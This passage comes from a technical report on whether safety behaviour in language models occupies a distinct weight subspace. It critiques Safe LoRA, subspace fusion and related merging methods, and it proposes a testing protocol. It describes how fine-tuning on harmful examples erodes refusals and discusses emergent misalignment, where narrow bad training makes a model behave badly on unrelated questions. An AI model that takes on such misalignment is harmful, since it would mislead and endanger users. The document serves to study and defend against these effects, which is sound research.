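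A merge would then keep the safety expert's changes inside the subspace and remove the other experts' changes there. This requires both conditions. If only the first held, a mathematics expert might use the same directions, and removing its changes there would reduce the merged model's mathematical ability. If only the second held, some safety changes could lie outside the subspace, where other experts' updates could interfere with them.

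### Safe LoRA and subspace-oriented model fusion

Two methods from 2024 assumed that safety could be located in this way. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates a safety subspace by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned chat version, which gives a difference V for each weight matrix. The method projects a LoRA update onto V's output directions and measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold, the projection replaces the update. Hsu and colleagues assume that V represents safety and that fine-tuning makes a model less safe when its updates depart from V.

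GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.06 originally and 2.63 after training on dialogue summaries mixed with some harmful examples. Projecting about 11 percent of the layers lowered the score to 1.30, while the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35 percent of its layers.

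These results don't show that V's directions are specific to safety. The exact projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the identity matrix if V is square and has full rank, so it would leave the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues mainly use a faster substitute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

This multiplies each output direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction. For an n × n matrix, the average multiplier is ‖V‖/n, which equals the root-mean-square entry of V. If both are 0.001 and the matrix has width 4,096, even a direction with 5 percent of V's energy would keep only a fifth of its size. The method therefore nearly deletes the update from each layer where it uses C.

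The scores fit this explanation. When Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of models trained only on harmful data, both models returned almost exactly to their original harmfulness. Their scores on MT-Bench, the instruction-following test, also returned close to the original values. For Llama-3, fine-tuning had raised the score from 5.18 to 5.85, and projection lowered it to 5.05. A useful control would be to delete the update from the same layers, which would show whether V does more than help choose them.

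In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use "subspace" to mean a selection of individual weights, not a set of singular directions. They apply a mask to every expert's task vector. Where the mask is zero, the merged model keeps the weight of the aligned model the experts started from. They train the mask with DPO to make the merged model prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

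In a merge of four experts by task arithmetic, the mask raised a harmlessness score based on pairwise comparisons from 56.9 to 81.7 on one set of questions and from 34.1 to 37.7 on another. Mathematics accuracy stayed at about 10 percent. But the mask has one trainable value for every entry of the task vector, so training it on safety data may teach the model safety instead of identifying which entries already encoded it.

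### Projecting task updates onto alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption directly on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four kinds of update:

- The alignment update is the released aligned model minus its base model.
- The safety update comes from training the base model only on answers labelled safe in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels.
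- The useful update comes from training the aligned or safety-tuned model on 20,000 mathematics problems.
- The harmful update comes from training the same starting model on 4,000 BeaverTails examples labelled unsafe.

For each matrix, they took the SVD of the alignment or safety update and projected the useful and harmful updates onto the output directions with the k largest singular values. If these directions were specific to safety, they should contain a larger share of the harmful update's energy than of the useful update's, and the projection should preserve harmful behaviour better than mathematical ability.

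The energy test showed no such difference. The retained energy rose in proportion to the number of directions. It was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and random directions retained about as much.

The effects on behaviour did depend on the directions. The table compares the largest half of the alignment update's directions with a random half. Mathematics is percentage accuracy on GSM8K after useful training. Harmfulness after harmful training is rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

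| Model | Mathematics: aligned, full update | Largest half, random half | Harmfulness: aligned, full update | Largest half, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47, 61 | 55, 53 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92, 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61, 72 | 65, 64 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81, 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74, 81 | 76, 74 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66, 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13, 36 | 25, 23 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51, 3.37 |
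| Llama-2-7B | 20, 30 | 26, 25 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61, 2.09 |

The largest directions preserved more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that they are not directions for safety. Changes in a safety subspace can damage safety as well as improve it, so such a subspace would also strengthen harmful updates. Only the effect on mathematics is therefore evidence against a safety subspace.

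However, the two effects may not be equally strong. Averaged over the five models, the largest half exceeded the random half by 22 percent of the full increase in harmfulness, but by only 14 percent of the full gain in mathematics. The mathematics differences are 0.01 to 0.02 in accuracy, small enough to be sampling error. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a complete separation than against a partial one.

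In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful data. Removing the largest alignment directions from the resulting update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but reduced mathematical ability faster. There was no sign that this removed the harmful part selectively.

Projecting an update onto random directions can lower harmfulness enough to be mistaken for a safety method. For Llama-2-7B trained on the mixture, projecting the update onto half as many random directions lowered harmfulness from 3.08 to 2.15 and mathematics accuracy from 30 to 25 percent. This undid 69 percent of the increase in harmfulness and half the gain in mathematics. Across the five models, random projections undid between 51 and 81 percent of the increase in harmfulness. A method said to use a safety subspace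 should therefore do better than a random projection of the same rank.

Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether the projections had simply made the models less capable or more likely to refuse. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Projecting single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

The tests with the safety update are less informative because the safety tuning was weak. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat model scored 1.74. Stronger safety training may change a different subspace of the weights.

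The researchers repeated the weight tests on a Llama-3.2-1B model that they safety-tuned only with DPO, using 10,000 examples, and found the same patterns. Of the models they tested, this one is the most similar to the preference-tuned experts that people merge. But it is only one small model, so it's uncertain whether the result holds for larger models or other preference data.

### The overlap between useful and harmful updates

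The alignment update's largest directions might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the updates with each other. For two updates A and B, they took the output directions needed to reach a chosen share of each update's energy, Q_A and Q_B, and calculated

overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

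A safety subspace would contain most of the alignment update and most of the harmful update, but little of the useful one. The alignment and harmful updates should then overlap more with each other than either does with the useful update. They could overlap despite having opposite effects, because reversing an update's sign leaves its subspace unchanged.

All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped the most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. When the researchers used the safety update instead, its overlap with the useful update was the strongest. So learning mathematics and learning to give harmful answers change many of the same directions, and a method that protects those directions would affect both.

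Part of the first result could come from how the updates were made. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's training. These differences don't explain the second result, where the useful and harmful updates again shared a starting point but overlapped less than the useful and safety updates did. Adding a second mathematics dataset and a second harmful one would show how much overlap to expect between two updates that teach the same thing.

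The test could also miss a small safety direction. Suppose the alignment update is diag(5, 0, 1), the harmful update is diag(5, 0, −1) and the useful update is diag(5, 2, 0). With a threshold of 80 percent of the energy, the test selects only direction 1 from each update, so every overlap is 1. Only direction 3 distinguishes the alignment update from the harmful one. It fails the first condition because it has little of the alignment update's energy, but a merge would still need to protect it.

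Altaf's DPO runs, whose largest directions were similar whether or not the model had learned the preferences, suggest that this could happen in practice.

### Evidence for a separate safety component

Some later results favour a partial separation. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) computed a safety vector by subtracting the weights of an unsafe model from those of a safe counterpart. They recorded the safe model's activations while it refused harmful requests, and kept only the part of the safety vector that lies in the main directions of those activations. They then added this part to models that fine-tuning had made less safe.

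The restriction made a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. Before any correction, the model refused 4 percent of the harmful requests in one test and classified 63 percent of questions correctly. RESTA, which adds the whole safety vector, raised refusals to 33 percent but lowered accuracy to 25 percent. The restricted version refused 100 percent of the requests, with 64 percent accuracy. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, where RESTA gave 94 percent refusals and 63 percent accuracy, and the restricted version gave 100 percent and 68 percent.

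This is good evidence that part of a safety update can restore refusals without harming another task. But it doesn't establish the second condition, that updates for other tasks don't use the same directions. Zhou and colleagues also enlarge the leading directions, so some of the improvement may come from the change in scale.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial requests from 40 to 8 percent, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2 to 70.2 percent. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate to nearly zero but lowered mathematics accuracy to 60.4 percent.

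They attribute the difference to the safety adapter's small overlap with the original weights. The largest inner product between the adapter's eight main input directions and those of the original weights was typically below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gave values above 0.4. Adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and they harmed general ability more.

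Eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a largest inner product of only about 0.04 with eight fixed ones, so a low value shows that the adapter overlaps little with the original model's main directions, not that safety has its own subspace. The inner product also compares the adapter with the original weights rather than with other experts' updates. A safety adapter and a mathematics adapter could both have low values and still overlap completely with each other.

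Methods that rely on safety subspaces also differ in how they treat them. Safe LoRA keeps the part of a new update that lies in the alignment directions, while *AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far a merge can move along such directions. If both improve safety, this may be because both make the update smaller. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which uses Safe LoRA's test to choose which layers to merge, constructed the subspace for Qwen-2 in two ways, once using the base model and once using a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were identical. This could mean that both versions captured the same safety directions, or that the result doesn't depend much on safety.

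*CSULoRA* (2026) estimates its subspace from an aligned model and its base, as Safe LoRA does, but shrinks the update's components instead of projecting them. This made fine-tuned models much safer while keeping most of what they had learned. But the paper calls the subspace a proxy that may be "entangled with non-safety-related learning directions". Projecting or shrinking an update can be useful on average without isolating safety.

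### Directions in activations and directions in weights

Safety could also have a distinct direction in a model's activations without having one in its weights. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Suppose movement along one direction u in this stream makes a refusal more likely. A layer's weight update can produce that movement through a component σuvᵀ, where the input direction v can be any of thousands. Many layers can contribute, so two experts could affect refusals in the same way through weight changes that have little in common. An expert could also change an earlier layer so that later, unchanged layers add more or less of u to the stream.

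Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a separate safety subspace in activations too. They recorded the models' activations for mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, then compared the main directions in each. The directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics prompts.

The activations could still be separable. For example, if useful prompts produced activations along +v and harmful prompts along −v, their subspaces would be identical, but a linear classifier could separate the two perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that earlier work has found activation directions that strongly affect refusals. They argue that this shows that one model can be controlled on particular prompts, not that a subspace stays specific to safety through further training.

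Research on emergent misalignment illustrates the difference between activations and weights. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identifies activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Before any harmful training, these directions already overlapped by 0.51 across four unrelated domains, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

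Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout training reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect, with rates of 26.6 and 26.7 percent. However, removing the directions from the activations also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the directions were not specific to broad misalignment. The experiment covers only one model and doesn't test merging, but it shows that a direction can matter in activations even when restricting weight changes in the same way has no effect.

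Safety may also depend on combinations of changes that no linear subspace can isolate. In the DPO adapter that Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied, the residual had almost no effect alone but was essential when added to the head. Refusals could depend on a similar interaction, for example if one change detects a harmful request and another turns that detection into a refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces and left nonlinear structure as an open question.

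### Safety in the common and task-specific parts

We can't assume that either the common or the task-specific part contains the safety behaviour. If safety training changes the same directions as mathematics training, Iso-CTS may place those directions in the common subspace and rescale them. If refusals depend on a direction with a small singular value that is found only in the safety expert, a method that keeps the directions with the largest singular values may drop it. Truncating either part can change safety, even if the merged model keeps its scores on other tasks.

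Safety may also be missing from the updates. When the experts start from an aligned model, as Yang and colleagues' did, much of the safety behaviour is already in the starting weights. A mathematics expert's update can weaken that behaviour without containing any component that looks like safety, so decomposing the updates won't show which safety behaviour could be lost. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that overlap with an estimated safety subspace can identify one kind of safety loss before a merge, but removing the overlap does not correct losses that come from outside the subspace.

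## Choosing directions by their effect and testing a split

Most of the methods so far keep or drop directions according to their singular values, and so did the main tests for safety subspaces. But a singular value measures only the change to the weights, not its effect on the output for real inputs. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* gives the average squared error in the output when a truncation drops some directions:

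error = sum over the dropped directions of σᵢ² × average of (vᵢ·x)²

Truncation by size uses only σᵢ. Suppose a layer update has two directions. The first has size 5, but only one input in a hundred matches its input pattern, with v·x = 1. The second has size 1, and v·x is 2 or −2 for every input.

| Direction | Size | Share of energy | Average (v·x)² | Average squared output change | Share of output change |
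|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 96% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% | 4 | 4 | 94% |

Keeping only the larger direction preserves 96 percent of the energy but only 6 percent of the change in the output. We need examples of the layer's inputs as well as its weights to measure the change in the output.

### Weighting directions by their inputs

An, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Task Vectors in Knowledge-Aware Subspace for Model Merging*, introduced a method called PAVE. It runs examples of each task through that task's expert and records the inputs X to each layer. It then takes the SVD of WC, where W is the expert's full weight matrix and C = XXᵀ measures how strongly the inputs match each pattern. PAVE keeps the r largest directions, undoes the weighting by multiplying by C⁻¹, and subtracts the base weights:

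ΔW_PAVE = SVD_r(WC)C⁻¹ − W_base

Any rule that merges task vectors can use the result.

PAVE decomposes the whole weight matrix W, not the layer update ΔW. If the truncation drops a part D of W, the new task vector is ΔW − D. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so D consists mostly of base-model weights, and adding several of these task vectors can remove the same part of the base model several times. This may be why An and colleagues drop so few directions. In their main language tests they dropped between 1/64 and 1/8 of the directions, and in Llama-2-7B they dropped only 4 to 16 of the roughly 4,096 in each matrix.

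The table gives average scores for merges of eight DeBERTa experts on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with 4,096 examples per task. The separate experts averaged 84.7. EMR-Merging uses a different mask for each task, so the user has to know the task at run time.

| Merging rule | Unmodified | Plain SVD | SVD-LLM | PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 51.0 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
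| TIES | 46.0 | 41.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| EMR-Merging | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

The two versions that use data, SVD-LLM and PAVE, did better than plain SVD in every row of the table. SVD-LLM uses a square root of C (a Cholesky factor), which minimizes the output error on the examples for a given rank. PAVE uses C itself, which gives common inputs even more weight. The plain SVD here decomposes the full weight matrix, so the table doesn't show whether PAVE is better than truncating the updates by size, as TSV-Merge does.

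PAVE's gains on generative models were small. When An and colleagues merged a mathematics expert and a coding expert, both based on Llama-2-7B, using 512 examples per task, PAVE raised task arithmetic's score from 34.3 to 34.5 percent on GSM8K and from 33.5 to 35.4 percent on HumanEval, a gain of three out of 164 coding problems.

Essential Subspace Merging (ESM), the method from *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, applies a similar idea to the layer update itself. It runs 32 unlabelled examples per task through the expert and calculates ΔWx, the change in each layer's output for each input x. Principal component analysis then finds the output directions that account for most of this change. ESM keeps the first k directions as the columns of a matrix P and replaces the update ΔW with PPᵀΔW. The average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions it drops. In the example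 above the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25, so ESM would keep the second direction. ESM then orthogonalizes the experts' directions much as TSV-Merge does, enlarges the parts of the merge with large weights, and shrinks those with small weights.

On ViT-B/16, replacing the SVD with this decomposition, without the rescaling, raised accuracy from 89.0 to 90.9 percent with eight experts and from 80.6 to 82.8 percent with 20. Iso-CTS, which needs no data, did about as well (91.1 and 82.4). With the rescaling, ESM reached 91.8 and 84.9 percent. The decomposition takes one to six seconds per task on a single graphics card. All the tests used image models, so we can't infer from them how well ESM would work on language experts.

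### Selecting directions by the loss gradient

A direction can change the output a great deal and still make the model worse. Xie, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks*, therefore estimate each direction's effect on the loss. They first merge LoRA experts by plain SVD truncation. At this merged model they compute the gradient of each task's loss from 64 validation examples, scale the gradients to equal length and add them to get G. Each singular direction of the combined update then gets a score:

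utility = −σuᵀGv

A direction's utility is a first-order estimate of how much the loss falls when the merge includes σuvᵀ. The method keeps the directions with the highest utility, up to the rank of the largest expert.

The estimate is rough. For 50 random directions, its rank correlation with the measured change in loss was 0.49, compared with 0.45 for size alone. With so few directions, that difference is too small to mean much. The estimate also fails for a direction whose size is already right, because the gradient along that direction is zero. The estimated utility is therefore zero, even if removing the direction would do great harm.

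Xie and colleagues merged experts in mathematics, instruction following and multilingual tasks, trained from three sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows each method's best results when the experts had different ranks.

| Model | Selection | Mathematics | Instruction following | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | By size | 42.4 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| 0.8B | By utility | 40.9 | 55.1 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
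| 2B | By size | 64.1 | 64.5 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| 2B | By utility | 61.5 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| 4B | By size | 84.2 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| 4B | By utility | 82.5 | 82.3 | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Xie and colleagues treat average differences below about 1.4 points as ties, so selecting directions by utility has no clear overall advantage. It raised instruction-following scores by 3 to 6.5 points and lowered mathematics scores by 1.5 to 2.6. Its results also varied less with rank. When all the 4B experts had the same rank, varying that rank from 4 to 32 changed the average score by at most 0.7 points with selection by utility, 1.3 with selection by size and 6.7 with TIES.

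The researchers attribute the difference in instruction following to the sizes of the experts' updates. The instruction expert had the smallest singular values. In one 0.8B merge, selection by size left it with 1 percent of the retained energy, while the mathematics expert had 93 percent. This is a danger for alignment experts, whose updates may also be small. But simple averaging, which discards nothing, scored about the same on instruction following as selection by size (49.7, 63.4 and 79.3 for the three models), so keeping the small expert's directions can't be the whole explanation. Selection by utility may also help by dropping directions of the other experts that interfere with the instruction expert.

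Scaling the gradients to equal length gives each task equal influence, which by itself favours small experts. TSV-Merge does something similar without data by giving each expert the same number of directions, but Xie and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### What calibration data can and cannot repair

Calibration data (the examples used to rank directions) can correct the mismatch between a direction's size and its effect, but only for inputs like those examples. How closely the examples must match the task seems to depend on the method. ESM scored 88.4 percent on eight ViT-B/32 tasks when calibrated on random images from each task, 88.4 with images from only one class per task, and 88.3 with images from ImageNet, a general image collection. With SVD instead of its own decomposition, it scored 86.6.

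An and colleagues found the opposite for language. When they pruned single RoBERTa experts using inputs from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, instead of the expert's own task, accuracy fell sharply on every task. One likely reason is that their method truncates the full weight matrix, so it can delete base-model abilities that the CoLA sentences don't use. ESM truncates only the update, which limits the damage.

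For alignment-tuned models, the mix of prompts can determine which behaviour is kept. Suppose an expert has a direction of size 2 for arithmetic and a direction of size 1 for refusals. On ordinary prompts, (v·x)² is 1 for the arithmetic direction and 0 for the refusal direction. On harmful requests, it is 0 for the arithmetic direction and 100 for the refusal direction.

| Harmful requests in the sample | Effect of arithmetic direction | Effect of refusal direction |
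|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 3.96 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 10 |

With no harmful requests in the sample, the refusal direction appears to do nothing. It ranks first only if harmful requests make up more than about 4 percent of the sample. Adding more ordinary prompts would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. Weighting cases by how often they occur in ordinary use would give rare but serious ones almost no weight, so developers have to decide how much weight to give them.

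Gradient-based selection also depends on the labels, so it would give high utility to a direction that reflects a labelling bias, such as a preference for longer answers. PAVE and ESM don't use labels to rank directions, but they can't remove this bias because they keep whatever has a large effect on the output. Using data to choose directions also can't separate two behaviours that depend on the same direction.

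### Predicting a failed merge from the weights

Two other measurements need only the weights, so a developer can use them before building a merge. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* turns the variance across experts into a warning for the whole merge. For each weight, let I be the variance of the T experts' changes, and let Ī be its average over the feed-forward layers. The score is

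score = c√(Ī/T)

where c is the strength at which the merge adds the average update to the base model. If the experts' changes consisted of a shared signal plus independent noise, this would estimate how much noise the merge adds to each weight. The calculation takes about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the score on 22 merges from four model families. They called a merge destructive if it nearly lost the ability to predict text or scored more than 10 points below the base model on six ability tests. A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They also predicted 14 outcomes in advance and got 12 right, whereas predicting "harmless" every time would have gotten nine right.

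The score seems to work mainly by detecting very large updates. Four of the five flagged merges included a Qwen2.5 coding model, which had gone through extensive further pre-training. The average squared size of the updates also separated the merges about as well as the variance did. One of the two missed merges combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. These two models presumably share most of their changes, so the variance between them was small, but the merged model scored only 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base model. A large common part can therefore damage a merge without triggering the warning.

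The score is a poor guide to alignment losses. Preference training usually changes the weights very little, so merges of preference-tuned experts will seldom reach the threshold, even if they refuse harmful requests less often or become less honest. For example, a merge of the Tulu 3 model with its DPO-trained version had the lowest score, 0.000002, and did not reduce performance on the ability tests. The researchers did not measure safety and recommend testing it separately.

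They also propose a repair, PRISM, which shrinks the entries of the average update and sets all but about 0.1 percent of them to zero. In a merge of Qwen2.5-7B mathematics and coding experts, PRISM raised the average score on six tests from 49.5 to 67.8, close to the base model's 68.0. But scaling the whole average update down to the same length as PRISM's gave 68.1, so most of the improvement on these tests came from hardly changing the base model. PRISM did better than simple scaling on coding, scoring 65.9 percent on HumanEval compared with 62.2.

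### Grouping experts by projection error

*GRAM* measures how much of each expert's update would be lost in a shared set of output directions. If the columns of Q are those directions, expert i's projection error is

Eᵢ = ‖(I − QQᵀ)ΔWᵢ‖²

The error is the energy of the update that lies outside the shared directions. In the running example, A = diag(3, 2, 0) and B = diag(3, 0, 1). If the shared directions are 1 and 2, A has no error and B has an error of 1, which is a tenth of B's energy. Like the subspace alignment ratio, the error does not depend on the inputs.

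When the error would be high, GRAM makes several merged models instead of one:

1. For each pair of experts, it takes their r main output directions, U_i and U_j, and computes the squared distance r − ‖U_iᵀU_j‖². This is 0 for identical subspaces and r for subspaces at right angles.
2. It averages the distances over the layers and sorts the experts into K groups with a standard clustering algorithm.
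3. It merges each group as TSV-Merge does, but gives more directions to experts with larger singular values.

Grouping eight tasks took about a second on a single graphics card. With two groups, GRAM averaged 83.8 on GLUE with Flan-T5-Base, compared with 81.7 for TSV-Merge and 84.6 for the separate experts. Grouping helped most on the two tasks measured as most at risk, whose experts were furthest from the rest. Scores rose by 8.1 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.5 points on sentence similarity.

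Some of the gain came from having two models. A random division into two groups of four scored 82.4, compared with 81.9 for a single group. GRAM's groups had six and two experts, so random groups of those sizes would be a fairer control. On ViT-B/32, merging everything into one group lowered the score by 3.4 points, but replacing the distance with one that ignores the geometry lowered it by only 0.5.

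When merging four medical experts of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GRAM improved on the untuned model by an average of 75.5 percent across ten measures, compared with 67.8 percent for TSV-Merge. More than half of GRAM's average improvement comes from one measure of word overlap, which rose from 1.05 to 5.62.

GRAM has to match each request to a group, and a small classifier did this correctly for every Flan-T5-Base example. Grouping could still be a problem for alignment experts, because a model should be honest and harmless on every request. If a safety expert's directions were far from those of the other experts, GRAM could put it in its own group, and the model that answers mathematics questions would then have none of the safety expert's changes.

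### A test for a proposed split

None of these measurements can establish whether part of an update is common to several alignment goals or specific to one. That requires behavioural tests with suitable controls. The procedure below is this report's own combination of controls from the studies discussed so far, not a published protocol.

1. **Fix the split before testing it.** Choose the layers, ranks, merging strength and calibration prompts in advance, and test on different prompts.
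2. **Evaluate each part alone.** Score the starting model, the starting model with each part added separately, and the starting model with both. The score with both parts, minus the two separate scores, plus the starting score, measures how much the parts depend on each other. For the DPO adapter whose head and residual worked only together, this is 22.6 − 0.7 − 15.7 + 16.1 = 22.3 points.
3. **Compare each part with the controls in the table below.** Use several random draws for the first two.
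4. **Vary the rank and the number of experts.** For each number, average over different selections of experts, so that one unusual expert doesn't determine the result. Include two experts trained on the same data with different random seeds, to show how much overlap to expect when the goal is identical. Also include one trained with half its preference labels swapped at random, as in Altaf's control, to show how much overlap arises without learning the preferences.
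5. **Score four things separately.** These are safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, honesty, and ability in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Control | Matches the tested part in | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The full update projected onto random directions, then rescaled | Rank and energy | Other directions of the update would work as well |
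| Random input and output patterns with the same singular values | Rank, energy and singular values | Any change of this size would have the same effect |
| The full update, scaled down | Energy | The effect comes from making the update smaller |

Equal energy doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the output, because random input patterns may match real inputs less often. The average squared output change is therefore also worth recording for every model. With five draws for each random control, two parts and four ranks, the procedure requires about 100 models for one expert. None needs training, and a first run at one rank would require about a quarter as many.

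Scoring each goal separately matters because an average can hide a trade-off between goals. For example, RESM's large gain on Llama came mostly from fewer refusals. The tests also need enough prompts. If two models get different verdicts on a tenth of the prompts, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 2,000 prompts.

A part is specific to safety if adding it alone makes answers to harmful requests safer than the controls do, without making the model refuse more harmless requests or lose ability. Removing it from the full expert should undo the improvement. A common part should help with every goal whose experts supposedly share it. If it helps with only one, it probably comes from a single expert with a large update. If a part does no better than its random controls, choosing it by singular directions has no advantage over a random choice of the same size.
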